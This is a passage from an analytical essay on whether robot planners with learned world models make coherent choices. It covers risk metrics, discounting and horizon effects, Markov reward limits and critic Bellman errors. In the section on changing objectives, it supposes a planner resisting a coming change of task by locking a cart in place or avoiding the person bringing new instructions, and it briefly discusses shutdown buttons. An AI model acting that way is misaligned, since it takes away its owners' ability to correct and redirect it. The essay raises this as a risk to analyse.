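The cost function and the predictions are the same in every row. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) use the term "risk metric" for a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. Only the first rule maximizes the expected value of $u = -c$, where $c$ is the built-in cost. The last rule also maximizes expected utility, but with a utility of $-c^2$. The four rules in between don't maximize the expectation of any utility function over outcomes. As the last rule shows, engineers can make a robot cautious without breaking any axiom, by making the penalty for a delay grow faster than its length. Majumdar and Pavone warn that reshaping the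 cost function this way can turn into "cost function hacking" and, if done carelessly, can make a robot behave irrationally.

### Averaging the state before applying the cost

Many planners never have several costs to combine, because their world model predicts only one future. According to *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026), LeWorldModel and many other systems score a single predicted endpoint. If the same situation can lead to several futures, a model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict their average. *MDN-VJEPA* (Yongchao Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, where the average of the two paths goes through the obstacle.

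Let $s$ be the hospital robot's final position in meters to the right of its charging dock, and let the cost be $s^2$. Plan A is a fast approach that ends a meter to the left or a meter to the right, with equal probability. Plan B is a slow approach that always ends half a meter to the right.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cost of the average state:} \quad & A: 0^2 = 0, & B: 0.5^2 = 0.25 \\
\text{average cost:} \quad & A: \tfrac12(-1)^2 + \tfrac12(1)^2 = 1, & B: 0.5^2 = 0.25
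\end{aligned}
$$

A planner that scores the average state picks A, because A's two possible misses cancel out. But A costs 1 either way, while B always costs 0.25.

This choice violates independence. Suppose plan L always ends a meter to the left and plan R always ends a meter to the right. The planner prefers B to L, since B scores 0.25 and L scores 1. Mixing L half and half with R gives plan A, which scores 0. Mixing B with R in the same way gives an average position of 0.75, which scores 0.5625. The planner now prefers the mixture containing L, although both mixtures contain the same half chance of R.

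Whether the robot is incoherent when it misses the dock depends on what its world model predicts. If the model predicts only that plan A will end at the dock, A is the best choice given that mistaken estimate, and the robot needs a better model. But if the model predicts both misses and the planner averages them before applying the cost, the robot has residual incoherence, because its own predictions imply that A is worse.

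Planning on the average is sometimes harmless. When the cost is $s^2$,

$$\text{average cost} = (\text{average state})^2 + \text{variance of the state},$$

and the planner leaves out only the last term. If the variance is the same for every plan, leaving it out can't change the ranking. In an earlier paper, Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, proves a version of this for states with many dimensions. It requires a squared-distance cost and normally distributed uncertainty that doesn't depend on the action. The last condition is demanding for a robot, because turning into a corridor it can't see makes the future less certain than waiting where it is. The theorem also doesn't cover V-JEPA 2-AC, whose cost adds up absolute differences instead of squares.

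### Planning with several futures

LeCun meant his planner to consider more than one possible future for each plan. His world model can take an extra input, called a latent variable, that represents what the robot doesn't know, such as whether someone has locked the kitchen door. Different values of this variable produce different futures. With two possibilities at each of 25 steps, a single plan has about 33 million futures, so the planner can examine only some of them. LeCun says it could minimize the average cost, or a combination of the average and the variance "so as to minimize risk". For games and other situations with an opponent, he suggests searching for the values of the latent variable that make the cost as high as possible. Of these rules, only minimizing the average cost maximizes expected utility with the built-in cost, and LeCun doesn't say when the planner should also take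 the variance into account.

At the start of 2026, Huang described the existing planners based on LeCun's ideas as largely deterministic. *VJEPA* proposes a world model that predicts a probability distribution over future encodings, and a planner that uses samples from it to minimize expected total cost. Huang describes averaging over many sampled futures, but the printed algorithm draws one future for each candidate plan and picks the plan with the lowest total, which favors plans that happen to draw a good future. Suppose plan C ends either at the dock or two meters away, with equal chance, so its average cost is 2. If the planner considers ten copies of C, the chance that at least one draws the future at the dock is more than 99.9%. That copy scores 0 and beats plan B, which always has a cost of 0.25. The planner has to draw several futures for the same plan to estimate its average cost.

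*MDN-VJEPA*, from October 2026, predicts a set of distinct futures, each with its own probability and spread, and picks one of them for the whole length of a plan. If it picked again at every step, a path could pass on the left at one moment and on the right at the next, and the planner would average the costs of paths that can't happen. In controlled experiments with branching futures, Huang found that planning with the full set could lead to substantially better decisions than planning with its average.

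LeCun's variance penalty counts uncertainty about the cost against a plan, but Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, count uncertainty about the future state in its favor. Their example is a robot looking for a fridge that is out of view. A model that predicts one future will tend to put the fridge where it stood in the training data. Their model draws several futures and measures how much they disagree, and the planner gives a bonus to plans with more disagreement, because a hidden goal is most likely to be somewhere the model can't predict. This raised success rates by up to 22% over LeWorldModel. The bonus may well lower average cost in the long run, since what the robot sees now can improve its later plans. But the planner doesn't calculate that benefit, so the size of the bonus is another setting engineers have to choose.

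### Penalties for risk

Suppose designers follow LeCun's second suggestion and score each plan by its average cost plus 3 times the variance. The hospital robot waits for an elevator, which is equally likely to come at once or after one minute. It can then go straight to the ward or take a detour that adds a minute.

- If it always goes straight, the total delay is 0 or 1. The average is 0.5 and the variance 0.25, so the score is $0.5 + 3 \times 0.25 = 1.25$.
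- If it takes the detour whenever the elevator comes at once, the total delay is always 1. The variance is 0, so the score is 1.

The robot therefore wastes a minute whenever it is lucky, so that every trip takes the same time. The second plan is never faster than the first and is slower half the time, so it is dominated. The robot chooses it because of the formula its designers wrote. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes similar behavior in an agent that first gets a reward of 0 or 1 by chance. With a large enough variance penalty, the agent's best policy is to choose the opposite reward next.

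A smaller penalty doesn't remove the problem. If the possible wait and the detour are both $k$ minutes, the robot wastes time whenever the weight on the variance is more than $2/k$, so any positive weight is too large when $k$ is large enough. Changing the units can also cause the problem. A weight of 0.1 is harmless when a one-minute wait is measured in minutes, but it makes the robot waste time if the engineers measure the wait as 60 seconds and keep the same weight.

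No utility function over total delays can express the robot's preference, even if we call it a liking for predictability, because variance is a property of the whole gamble and not of any one outcome.

Majumdar and Pavone use a similar example to argue against variance penalties, which they say are very popular in robotics. They propose six axioms for risk metrics. Variance penalties violate one of these, monotonicity, which says that a plan that costs at least as much as another in every case should count as at least as risky. Value at risk, another popular rule, satisfies monotonicity, but it scores a plan by the cost that the plan has at most a chosen probability of exceeding, so the score doesn't reflect how bad the cases beyond that cost are. In one of their examples, value at risk rates a plan with a 20% chance of costing ten billion as less risky than another plan, because it costs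 0.01 less in a milder case.

They recommend rules such as conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst share of cases. It satisfies all six of their axioms, and in 2014 an international committee of bank regulators adopted it in place of value at risk for market risk. But it violates independence. Suppose a robot scores plans by the average of their worst half:

| Option | Possible delays | Average of worst half |
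|---|---|---|
| D | 4 for certain | 4 |
| E | 0 or 6, equally likely | 6 |
| D, with a half chance of cancellation | 0 or 4, equally likely | 4 |
| E, with a half chance of cancellation | 0 (three-quarters), 6 (one-quarter) | 3 |

The robot prefers D to E, but if there is a 50% chance that the hospital will cancel the trip at no cost, it prefers E to D. This is the same reversal as in Allais's example.

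A good reason to want such a rule is that the world model's probabilities may be wrong, and a planner that minimizes average cost takes them at face value. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a survey, explains that conditional value at risk can also be read as robustness to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Under the worst-half rule, the planner acts as if an opponent could multiply the probability of any outcome by up to two. In option E, the opponent makes a delay of 6 certain. With the chance of cancellation, it can raise the probability of that delay only from a quarter to a half. The planner's pessimistic probabilities thus change from plan to plan, and no single set fits both choices.

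Worst-case planning is the extreme form of this pessimism, and it violates continuity as well as independence. If the elevator could jam on either of two routes, and a jam is the worst possible outcome, the robot is indifferent between the routes even if one is usually much faster. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would stay in the garage.

The independence axiom rules out some risk-sensitive objectives, including variance penalties, conditional value at risk and worst-case planning. But a robot that minimizes its average squared delay is sensitive to risk and satisfies the axiom, so *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is too broad in stating that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives.

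### Guardrails

If breaking one of LeCun's guardrails has a finite cost, a robot that minimizes average cost will risk breaking it whenever that lowers other costs enough. For instance, if a collision costs 1,000 and a minute of delay costs 1, the robot will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision to save two minutes. Minimizing average cost satisfies all four axioms, so designers who don't want the robot to make that trade have to use some other rule.

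One option is to give safety absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. The paper shows that this axiom violates continuity. Let $P$ and $Q$ be safe plans, with $P$ better than $Q$, and let $X$ be the unsafe outcome. Continuity requires some gamble between $P$ and $X$ to be as good as $Q$. No such gamble exists, because any chance of $X$ makes a gamble worse than $Q$, and a gamble with no chance of $X$ is just $P$, which is better than $Q$.

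The other three axioms can still hold. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy these three axioms acts as if its utility were a list of numbers, which it compares in order. Here the first number reflects the probability of staying safe, and the second, which matters only when plans tie on the first, is the expected utility of everything else. In practice, a moving robot always has some predicted chance of a collision, and the predictions for two plans will almost never be exactly equal. The second number would then hardly ever matter, and the robot might stay in its storage room because the risk there is a millionth lower. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that these cases may be uncommon.

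Designers could instead cap the risk, so that the robot takes the fastest plan with no more than a 1% chance of a collision. If the fast route takes 5 minutes with a 1.5% risk and the slow route takes 20 minutes with no risk, the robot prefers the slow route. But if each route is mixed half and half with a safe 10-minute trip, the mixture with the fast route has a risk of 0.75% and takes 7.5 minutes on average, against 15 minutes for the other. The robot now prefers the mixture with the fast route, which violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives examples in which objectives with constraints of this kind violate both independence and continuity. The best policy under such a cap may also be random. In a choice between the original two routes, the robot would do best to take the fast one two-thirds of the time, which brings the risk to exactly 1%.

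A cap on each plan also does little to limit the total. If a robot carries out 100 plans, each with an independent 0.9% chance of a collision, every plan is within the cap, but the chance of at least one collision is

$$1 - 0.991^{100} \approx 0.60.$$

Receding-horizon planning makes this worse, because the robot makes a new plan every few steps and the cap applies separately to each plan. Designers could set a cap for a whole day instead. The robot would then have to track the risks it had already taken, and someone would have to decide what it should do if it reached the cap by noon.

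### The case for breaking the axioms on purpose

Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that AI systems should have absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much value they would produce. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, its goals are far more likely to be wrong than the killing is to be right. A ban that ignores the system's calculations therefore protects people when the designers have written the wrong objective. Barrington also thinks constraints could help with shutdown. A system could prefer that nobody press its shutdown button and still have a duty not to interfere, so its designers wouldn't need to make it exactly indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

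A ban on every act with any risk of killing someone would rule out driving to the supermarket. Barrington's agent therefore calculates how serious a violation it should expect from each act, taking probabilities into account, and rounds the result. Small risks round to zero, and the agent then chooses by expected value. To stop it from splitting a forbidden act into many small risks, Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risk.

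Barrington accepts that such an agent doesn't maximize expected value and gives an example. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is about to fire, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only scare her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives, and a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero. He should therefore pull the trigger, since it might save many people. But if he knew that the chamber was loaded, it would be wrong to pull the trigger because of his duty not to kill, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten her. He should pull the trigger only because he doesn't know whether the chamber is loaded, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence.

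Barrington replies to the coherence argument that money pumps show only that an agent ends up with a worse outcome than it could have had, and an agent with duties doesn't judge its acts by outcomes alone. Training wouldn't necessarily remove the constraints either, because developers could penalize a system for taking a forbidden risk even when nothing goes wrong, or add a separate module that vetoes risky plans. This seems right as long as the penalty or the veto works as intended, but a planner that searches widely may find dangerous plans that a learned veto module fails to recognize.

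The constraints also have a drawback, which is that they can give an agent a reason to avoid information. Even if Ronnie could check the chamber without giving anything up, he would have a reason not to look, because finding the bullet there would oblige him to let the others die. A robot with similar constraints might do better by its own standards if it left a camera switched off.

Designers may still accept this drawback, and no theorem proves them wrong. But any planner they build will have a rule for handling uncertainty, even if it predicts only one future and nobody chose the rule deliberately. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that robots could learn their attitude to risk from people, and they imagine regulators one day requiring approved risk metrics. In a planner with a built-in cost, whoever writes the scoring rule determines whether independence and continuity hold.

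## Do the system's choices stay consistent over time?

The hospital robot satisfies all four axioms each time it makes a plan by minimizing average cost. But it makes a new plan every few steps, and the actions it takes under successive plans can together form a dominated strategy.

### Short horizons

Suppose a piece of string has caught in one of the robot's wheels. Stopping to remove it carries a one-time penalty of 3, while driving on with it carries a penalty of 1 per step for the extra battery charge used. A robot that plans two steps ahead compares 3 with 2 and drives on. One step later it faces the same choice, so it drives on again. After ten steps its penalties total 10, compared with 3 if it had removed the string at the start, and the string is still in the wheel.

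The robot never changed its plan, which at every step was to keep driving. It wasted charge because it ignored everything after the second step. A four-step horizon would be long enough here, since driving for four steps uses 4 units of charge, but a repair that uses 30 units would need a horizon of 31 steps.

*WorldPlanner* (2025) reports that most planners with learned world models look only a short way ahead. Replanning from new observations doesn't make up for this. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a planner that simulates five steps can't reach a target twenty steps away in any future it simulates. In the paper's experiments, simulating more steps raised success more than replanning did, even with the same amount of computation.

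A critic solves this problem, as it did for the robot waiting in the lobby. If the string is still in the wheel after two steps, the lowest cost still to come is 3, because the robot can remove it then. Adding this to the score changes the decision:

| Plan for the next two steps | Cost within two steps | Cost still to come | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the string now | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drive one step, then remove it | 4 | 0 | 4 |
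| Drive two steps | 2 | 3 | 5 |

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) gives the general result. Let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest total cost that the robot can achieve from state $s$ onward. If the planner adds $V^*$ of the last state it considers, it makes the best choice for the whole future even when it plans only one step ahead. (The result is exact only if no constraints apply beyond the horizon.) It follows from the recursion

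$$V^*(s) = \min_a \,[\,c(s,a) + V^*(s')\,],$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to.

Planning more steps ahead also makes the planner less sensitive to a poor estimate. A robot that plans one step ahead removes the string only if its critic estimates the remaining cost at more than 2. With two steps, any estimate above 1 is enough, and with three, any estimate above 0. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PETS, an older planner without a critic, can account for distant rewards only by simulating all the way to them.

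### Plans that the robot keeps putting off

A short horizon can also make an agent abandon its plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can collect a single prize at any step. The prize is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent considers only rewards at the current step and the next. At step 1, it plans to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2, it can also consider the 3/4 available at step 3, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing.

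The agent fails because its window moves forward with it. An agent that counts all rewards up to a fixed date, such as step 10, would wait until step 10 and collect 10/11, as it planned at the start. Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth without serious trouble, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

Robot planners can also have this problem, which Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) call "horizon-reset procrastination" in *LePlanner*. LeWorldModel's planner scores only the endpoint, so a plan that reaches the goal in its first block of actions and stays there scores no better than one that arrives in the fifth block. If the planner picks the slow plan, carries out one block and plans again, the deadline moves one block later, and it may pick a slow plan again.

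On Push-T, an object-pushing task, a planner using the cross-entropy method succeeded in 34% of trials when it replanned after every block of actions and in 90% when it carried out five blocks before replanning. Replanning more often should have helped, because each new observation lets the planner correct its mistakes. Procrastination may not explain the whole gap. Each search is partly random, so the planner could also waste moves by switching between different ways of pushing the object.

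Bansal and colleagues changed the objective used to train their own controller. They take a state that a recorded trajectory reached $q$ blocks later, make it the goal, and minimize

$$d_q + \frac{\lambda}{H-q}\sum_{j=q+1}^{H} d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the predicted distance from the goal after block $j$ and $H$ is the length of the plan. The first term penalizes the controller for arriving later than the recording did, and the second for leaving again. This controller succeeded in 94% of Push-T trials when it replanned after every block and in 88% when it replanned after five.

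### Which ways of discounting keep plans stable?

Ignoring costs beyond a horizon is an abrupt kind of discounting. Designers can instead discount later costs gradually, but many ways of doing so also make plans unstable.

Suppose the robot counts costs at the current step in full and halves all later costs. Removing the string now still scores 3. Driving on for one step and then removing it scores $1 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 2.5$, so the robot plans to do that. At the next step, the cost of removing the string counts in full, so the robot again compares 3 with 2.5 and puts the job off. It ends up driving on for all ten steps. At the outset, it would have scored that at $1 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 5.5$, which is worse than removing the string at once.

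The economist Robert Strotz called this the "mañana effect" and, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), traced it to discounting by distance from the present. Someone may care more about drinking champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and that extra weight stays the same as the date approaches. But if they care less about September 26 because it is months away, the weight they give it grows as the day gets closer, and their plans may change.

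Strotz proved that when weights depend on distance in this way, plans are guaranteed to stay stable only if each step of delay reduces the weight by the same factor. Let $w(n)$ be the weight of a cost $n$ steps away. The robot's comparison between a cost $n$ steps away and one $n+1$ steps away depends on the ratio $w(n+1)/w(n)$. One step later, the same two costs are $n-1$ and $n$ steps away, so the comparison depends on $w(n)/w(n-1)$. The two ratios must be equal for every $n$, so $w(n) = \gamma^n$.

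| Discounting scheme | Now | 1 step away | 2 steps away | 3 steps away | Stable plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor of 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | Yes |
| All later costs halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Two-step horizon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic, $1/(1+n)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | No |

Economists often use hyperbolic discounting to describe people's choices. Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days, but would take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. With the weights in the last row and a step of one day, 110 dollars in 31 days is worth $110/32 \approx 3.44$ and 100 dollars in 30 days is worth $100/31 \approx 3.23$, while 110 dollars tomorrow is worth $110/2 = 55$ and 100 dollars today is worth 100.

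Lattimore and Hutter extend Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. An agent's plans remain stable in every environment if and only if, at each later time, its weights for the remaining dates are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. This condition holds for a fixed end date but not for a horizon that moves forward as the agent ages.

Stable plans can still be shortsighted. With a constant discount factor above 2/3, the robot removes the string at once. With a factor below 2/3, it never plans to remove the string and never does. It still loses 10 over ten steps, but its choice is correct by its own discounted standard.

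Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent loses little by changing plans when the weights it uses at different times differ only slightly, so rounding errors are harmless. Ignoring the future beyond some cutoff is also fairly safe if the cutoff is far enough away. With a discount factor of 0.9, steps beyond the fiftieth carry about 0.5% of the total weight, but steps beyond the fifth carry 59%. Ignoring everything after five steps is a large departure unless a critic estimates the value of the later steps.

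Penalties for variance also make plans unstable, as *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) notes. With a large enough penalty, the robot waiting for an elevator planned a pointless detour in case the elevator came at once. If the elevator does come at once and the robot replans, the detour no longer reduces any uncertainty. Going straight now has the lower score, 0 against 1 for the detour, so the robot changes its plan and, in this case, saves a minute.

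### Two remedies

Strotz thought that people who know their plans are unstable can respond in two ways, one of which is to precommit. Ulysses did this when he told his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. A planner precommits when it carries out several groups of actions before replanning, as the one on Push-T did when it succeeded in 90% of trials. It then can't react if someone moves the block before it replans. Strotz believed this kind of uncertainty was why people don't precommit more often.

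The alternative is what Strotz called consistent planning, in which the agent considers only plans that it will carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and look for a policy that no player has a reason to abandon. They prove that at least one such policy always exists, but there may be several. The prize example has two. In one, the agent waits at step 1 and collects 2/3 at step 2. In the other, it would pass at step 2, so it takes 1/2 at step 1 because it can't see any other prize within its window. In general, the players have no way to determine which policy to follow, which Lattimore and Hutter regard as another reason to choose a consistent discounting scheme from the start.

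### What adding up costs presupposes

A constant discount factor keeps plans stable, but it also limits the goals a machine can have. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can describe all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out what must be true of someone's preferences for the hypothesis to hold.

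If preferences over whole histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function $u$ represents them. Designers could then reward the machine at each step with the change in $u$, but to calculate that change they might need a record of everything that had happened so far. A reward that depends only on the latest step, called a Markov reward, requires a fifth axiom. Let $t \cdot A$ be the history in which step $t$ comes first and $A$ follows. The axiom says that for any histories $A$ and $B$,

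$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In terms of utility, this means

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$ for some reward $r$, which makes the utility of a history a discounted sum of rewards. Since $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories can shrink or erase the difference in their utilities but can't reverse it.

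Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to keep to the same side in two corridors so that people know where to expect it, but doesn't care which side. In the second corridor, keeping left is better than keeping right if the robot kept left in the first, and worse if it kept right. No Markov reward based only on the robot's current corridor and action can express this. If always keeping left and always keeping right both earn the maximum reward, both sides must be optimal in each corridor, so switching sides earns the maximum too.

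Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a counterexample with the same structure. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. Abel and colleagues prove that under each definition, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

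Designers can often avoid the problem by adding memory. If the description of the robot's state records which side it chose in the first corridor, a reward can penalize switching in the second. So engineers who write a penalty as a sum over states have to decide what the robot should remember as well as what it should avoid.

### Discount factors that vary

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a single discount factor is too restrictive even for rational agents. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with low, middle and high paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns seemingly reasonable utilities to several routes and shows that no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor can reproduce them if the state records only which path the agent is on. With a factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit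 the utilities of some routes put two others in the wrong order.

Pitis starts instead from seven axioms. One of them, dynamic consistency, says that the agent's preferences today about what to do tomorrow must match its preferences tomorrow. From these axioms he derives

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s',\Pi)],$$

where $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following policy $\Pi$. The factor $\Gamma$ can depend on the state and the action, and can even exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

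This is consistent with Strotz, who considered weights that depend on how far in the future an event is. Pitis's factor depends on where the agent is and what it does. If the robot's designers want it to discount more heavily whenever its route goes through the loading bay, where it often breaks down, it will apply the same factor to that part of the route however far in the future it gets there, so its plans can remain stable.

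Combining several goals is harder. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that values both work and play. Playing earns 0.5 per day with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 per day with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
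| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow it faces the same four values and plays again, so it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table. Each goal uses a constant discount factor and would produce stable plans by itself, but their sum doesn't.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and treat two options as equally good whenever they are equally good for every separate goal. An earlier theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values. To be dynamically consistent, this sum must have the same discount factor as every goal in it, which is impossible if the goals' factors differ. The agent can avoid the inconsistency by remembering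 what it has already done, and Pitis's method for this needs only one extra parameter per goal.

The result matters for LeCun's cost module, a weighted sum of separate costs. The module avoids this problem if every term uses the same discount factor. But an engineer might reasonably discount a patient's waiting time steeply and wear on the robot's motors slowly. The robot might then postpone maintenance every day, even though each term looks sensible and the planner adds them up correctly.

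### When the objective changes

So far, the robot has had one cost function. In practice, people give robots one task after another, and the cost function changes with each task. Suppose a robot gets a photograph of a cart beside the elevators as its goal, and uses 2 units of charge to push the cart there from the lobby. It then gets a photograph of the cart in the lobby and uses 2 more units to push it back. The cart is where it started, and the battery has lost 4 units.

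No single utility function over the cart's position, measured in units of charge, would justify both moves. It would need

$$u(\text{elevators}) - 2 > u(\text{lobby}) \quad \text{and} \quad u(\text{lobby}) - 2 > u(\text{elevators}),$$

and adding these gives $-4 > 0$. But the program never contained such a function. It contained a formula for the distance between the predicted state and whatever photograph it had been given. That formula stayed the same, and the robot minimized it both times. By the objective that its designers built in, the robot was coherent.

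Whether anyone was incoherent depends on why the tasks changed. If a nurse needed the cart beside the elevators for an hour, both trips were useful, as with Grace's travelers who fly to Paris and home again. If one person ordered both moves for no reason and learned nothing in between, they wasted the charge. If a nurse wanted the cart upstairs and a porter wanted it in the lobby, each may have consistent preferences, but the hospital loses the charge because they disagree. Strotz saw a similar conflict within a single person, whom he described as "an infinity of individuals" over time, and he doubted that economists could say which of them should decide.

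Abel and colleagues distinguish Alice, who chooses the rewards, from Bob, who pursues them. Alice's preferences can be inconsistent even if Bob pursues each reward consistently. This distinction helps less when no person chose the change. In LeCun's design, the configurator can change the weights in the cost function by itself. Suppose it triples the weight on battery use whenever the charge falls below 50%. A delivery robot leaves its dock at 51%, drops to 49% in the corridor, turns back, charges to 51% and sets out again, so it never delivers the parcel. The inconsistency is in the system, because nobody asked for this behavior.

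Engineers could fix this inconsistency by having the planner score each predicted state with the weights the configurator would set in that state. The weights would then be part of one fixed cost function, and a planner that looked far enough ahead would predict that setting out at 51% leads to turning back.

The same fix would be riskier when people make the changes. Suppose the robot's planner had the sole objective of keeping the cart beside the elevators, looked far into the future, and predicted that someone would soon give it a new task. It could improve its predicted result by locking the cart to the wall or avoiding the person with the new instructions. This would be precommitment in Strotz's sense, and it is close to Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems would protect their utility functions. A robot that plans only to the end of its current task has no such reason to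 resist. It may make some pointless trips, but its owners can still change its instructions.

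## What inconsistencies does a learned critic introduce?

A critic can make up for a short planning horizon, but its estimates for neighboring states can contradict each other. A planner that relies on them may give up reward that was available according to its own objective and world model.

### Bellman consistency

For a robot that maximizes reward, let $V^*(s)$ be the largest discounted total that it can collect from state $s$ onward. The recursion for the lowest cost then becomes the Bellman equation:

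$$V^*(s) = \max_a \,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\,],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$. If the action can lead to several states, we average $V^*(s')$ over them. The equation holds because the best course of action from $s$ is some first action followed by the best course of action from wherever that leads.

A critic $V$ is Bellman consistent if it satisfies the Bellman equation at every state. Where it doesn't, the difference between the two sides is its Bellman error. An engineer can compute this error from the reward function, the world model and the critic, without running the robot.

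If $\gamma$ is less than 1, a critic with small Bellman errors must be accurate. Let $e$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $V^*$ at any state, and $\delta$ the largest Bellman error. Putting $V$ in place of $V^*$ on the right-hand side changes the result by at most $\gamma e$, so

$$e \le \delta + \gamma e, \quad \text{that is,} \quad e \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

A critic with no Bellman error anywhere gives exactly correct values for the world that the world model describes. Any remaining mistakes come from the world model or the predicted rewards.

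### A money pump with two doors

Suppose the hospital robot is at one of two doors, A and B. At either door it can leave the building, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, or it can pay 0.05 to switch to the other door. The discount factor is 0.9, and the critic wrongly values both doors at 1.2. A planner that looks one step ahead compares

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{leave:} \quad & 1, \\
\text{switch:} \quad & -0.05 + 0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.03.
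\end{aligned}
$$

The robot loses 0.05 by going to the other door, where it faces the same comparison and switches again. It repeats this forever, so its discounted total is $-0.05/(1-0.9) = -0.5$, although it could have had 1 by leaving at once.

The robot is caught in a money pump even though no trader is exploiting it. Its reward function never changes, its world model predicts every move correctly, and its preferences at each door are complete and transitive. Yet switching forever is a dominated strategy by the robot's own standards, because both doors offer the same reward and every switch carries a penalty.

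With the correct value of 1 for both doors, switching scores 0.85 and the robot leaves. It also leaves if it keeps the faulty critic but plans two steps ahead:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{switch, then leave:} \quad & -0.05 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.85, \\
\text{switch twice:} \quad & -0.05 - 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.81 \times 1.2 \approx 0.88.
\end{aligned}
$$

The fault shows up in the Bellman equation. The critic values door A at 1.2, but the best score available there is 1.03, so the Bellman error is 0.17. If engineers replace both values with 1.03, the score for switching is about 0.88 and the robot leaves. A second replacement lowers both values to the correct 1. The repair requires no new data because the system already contains all the numbers it needs.

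Planning further ahead gives the robot some protection, but a planner that looks $n$ steps ahead still keeps switching if the critic values both doors at more than $1.5/0.9^n - 0.5$.

| Steps planned | Value above which the robot never leaves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 3.80 |

A critic that keeps learning also limits the loss. Suppose that after every switch, the critic adjusts its value for the door the robot has just left, moving it a tenth of the way toward the score of the switch. The robot then pays three times and leaves. It pays forever only if the critic is frozen or something prevents the critic from learning from the robot's mistakes.

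Values that are too low cause a different problem. Suppose leaving through B earns 2, leaving through A earns 1, and the critic values B at 1. At door A, switching to B scores 0.85, so the robot leaves through A. According to its own world model and reward function, it could have gone to B and left for a discounted total of 1.75. Leaving through A is therefore also a dominated choice, but the robot makes it only once because the task then ends. An underestimate can last longer than an overestimate, though, because the robot avoids B, where it would find out that the critic is wrong.

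### Inconsistent values and plain mistakes

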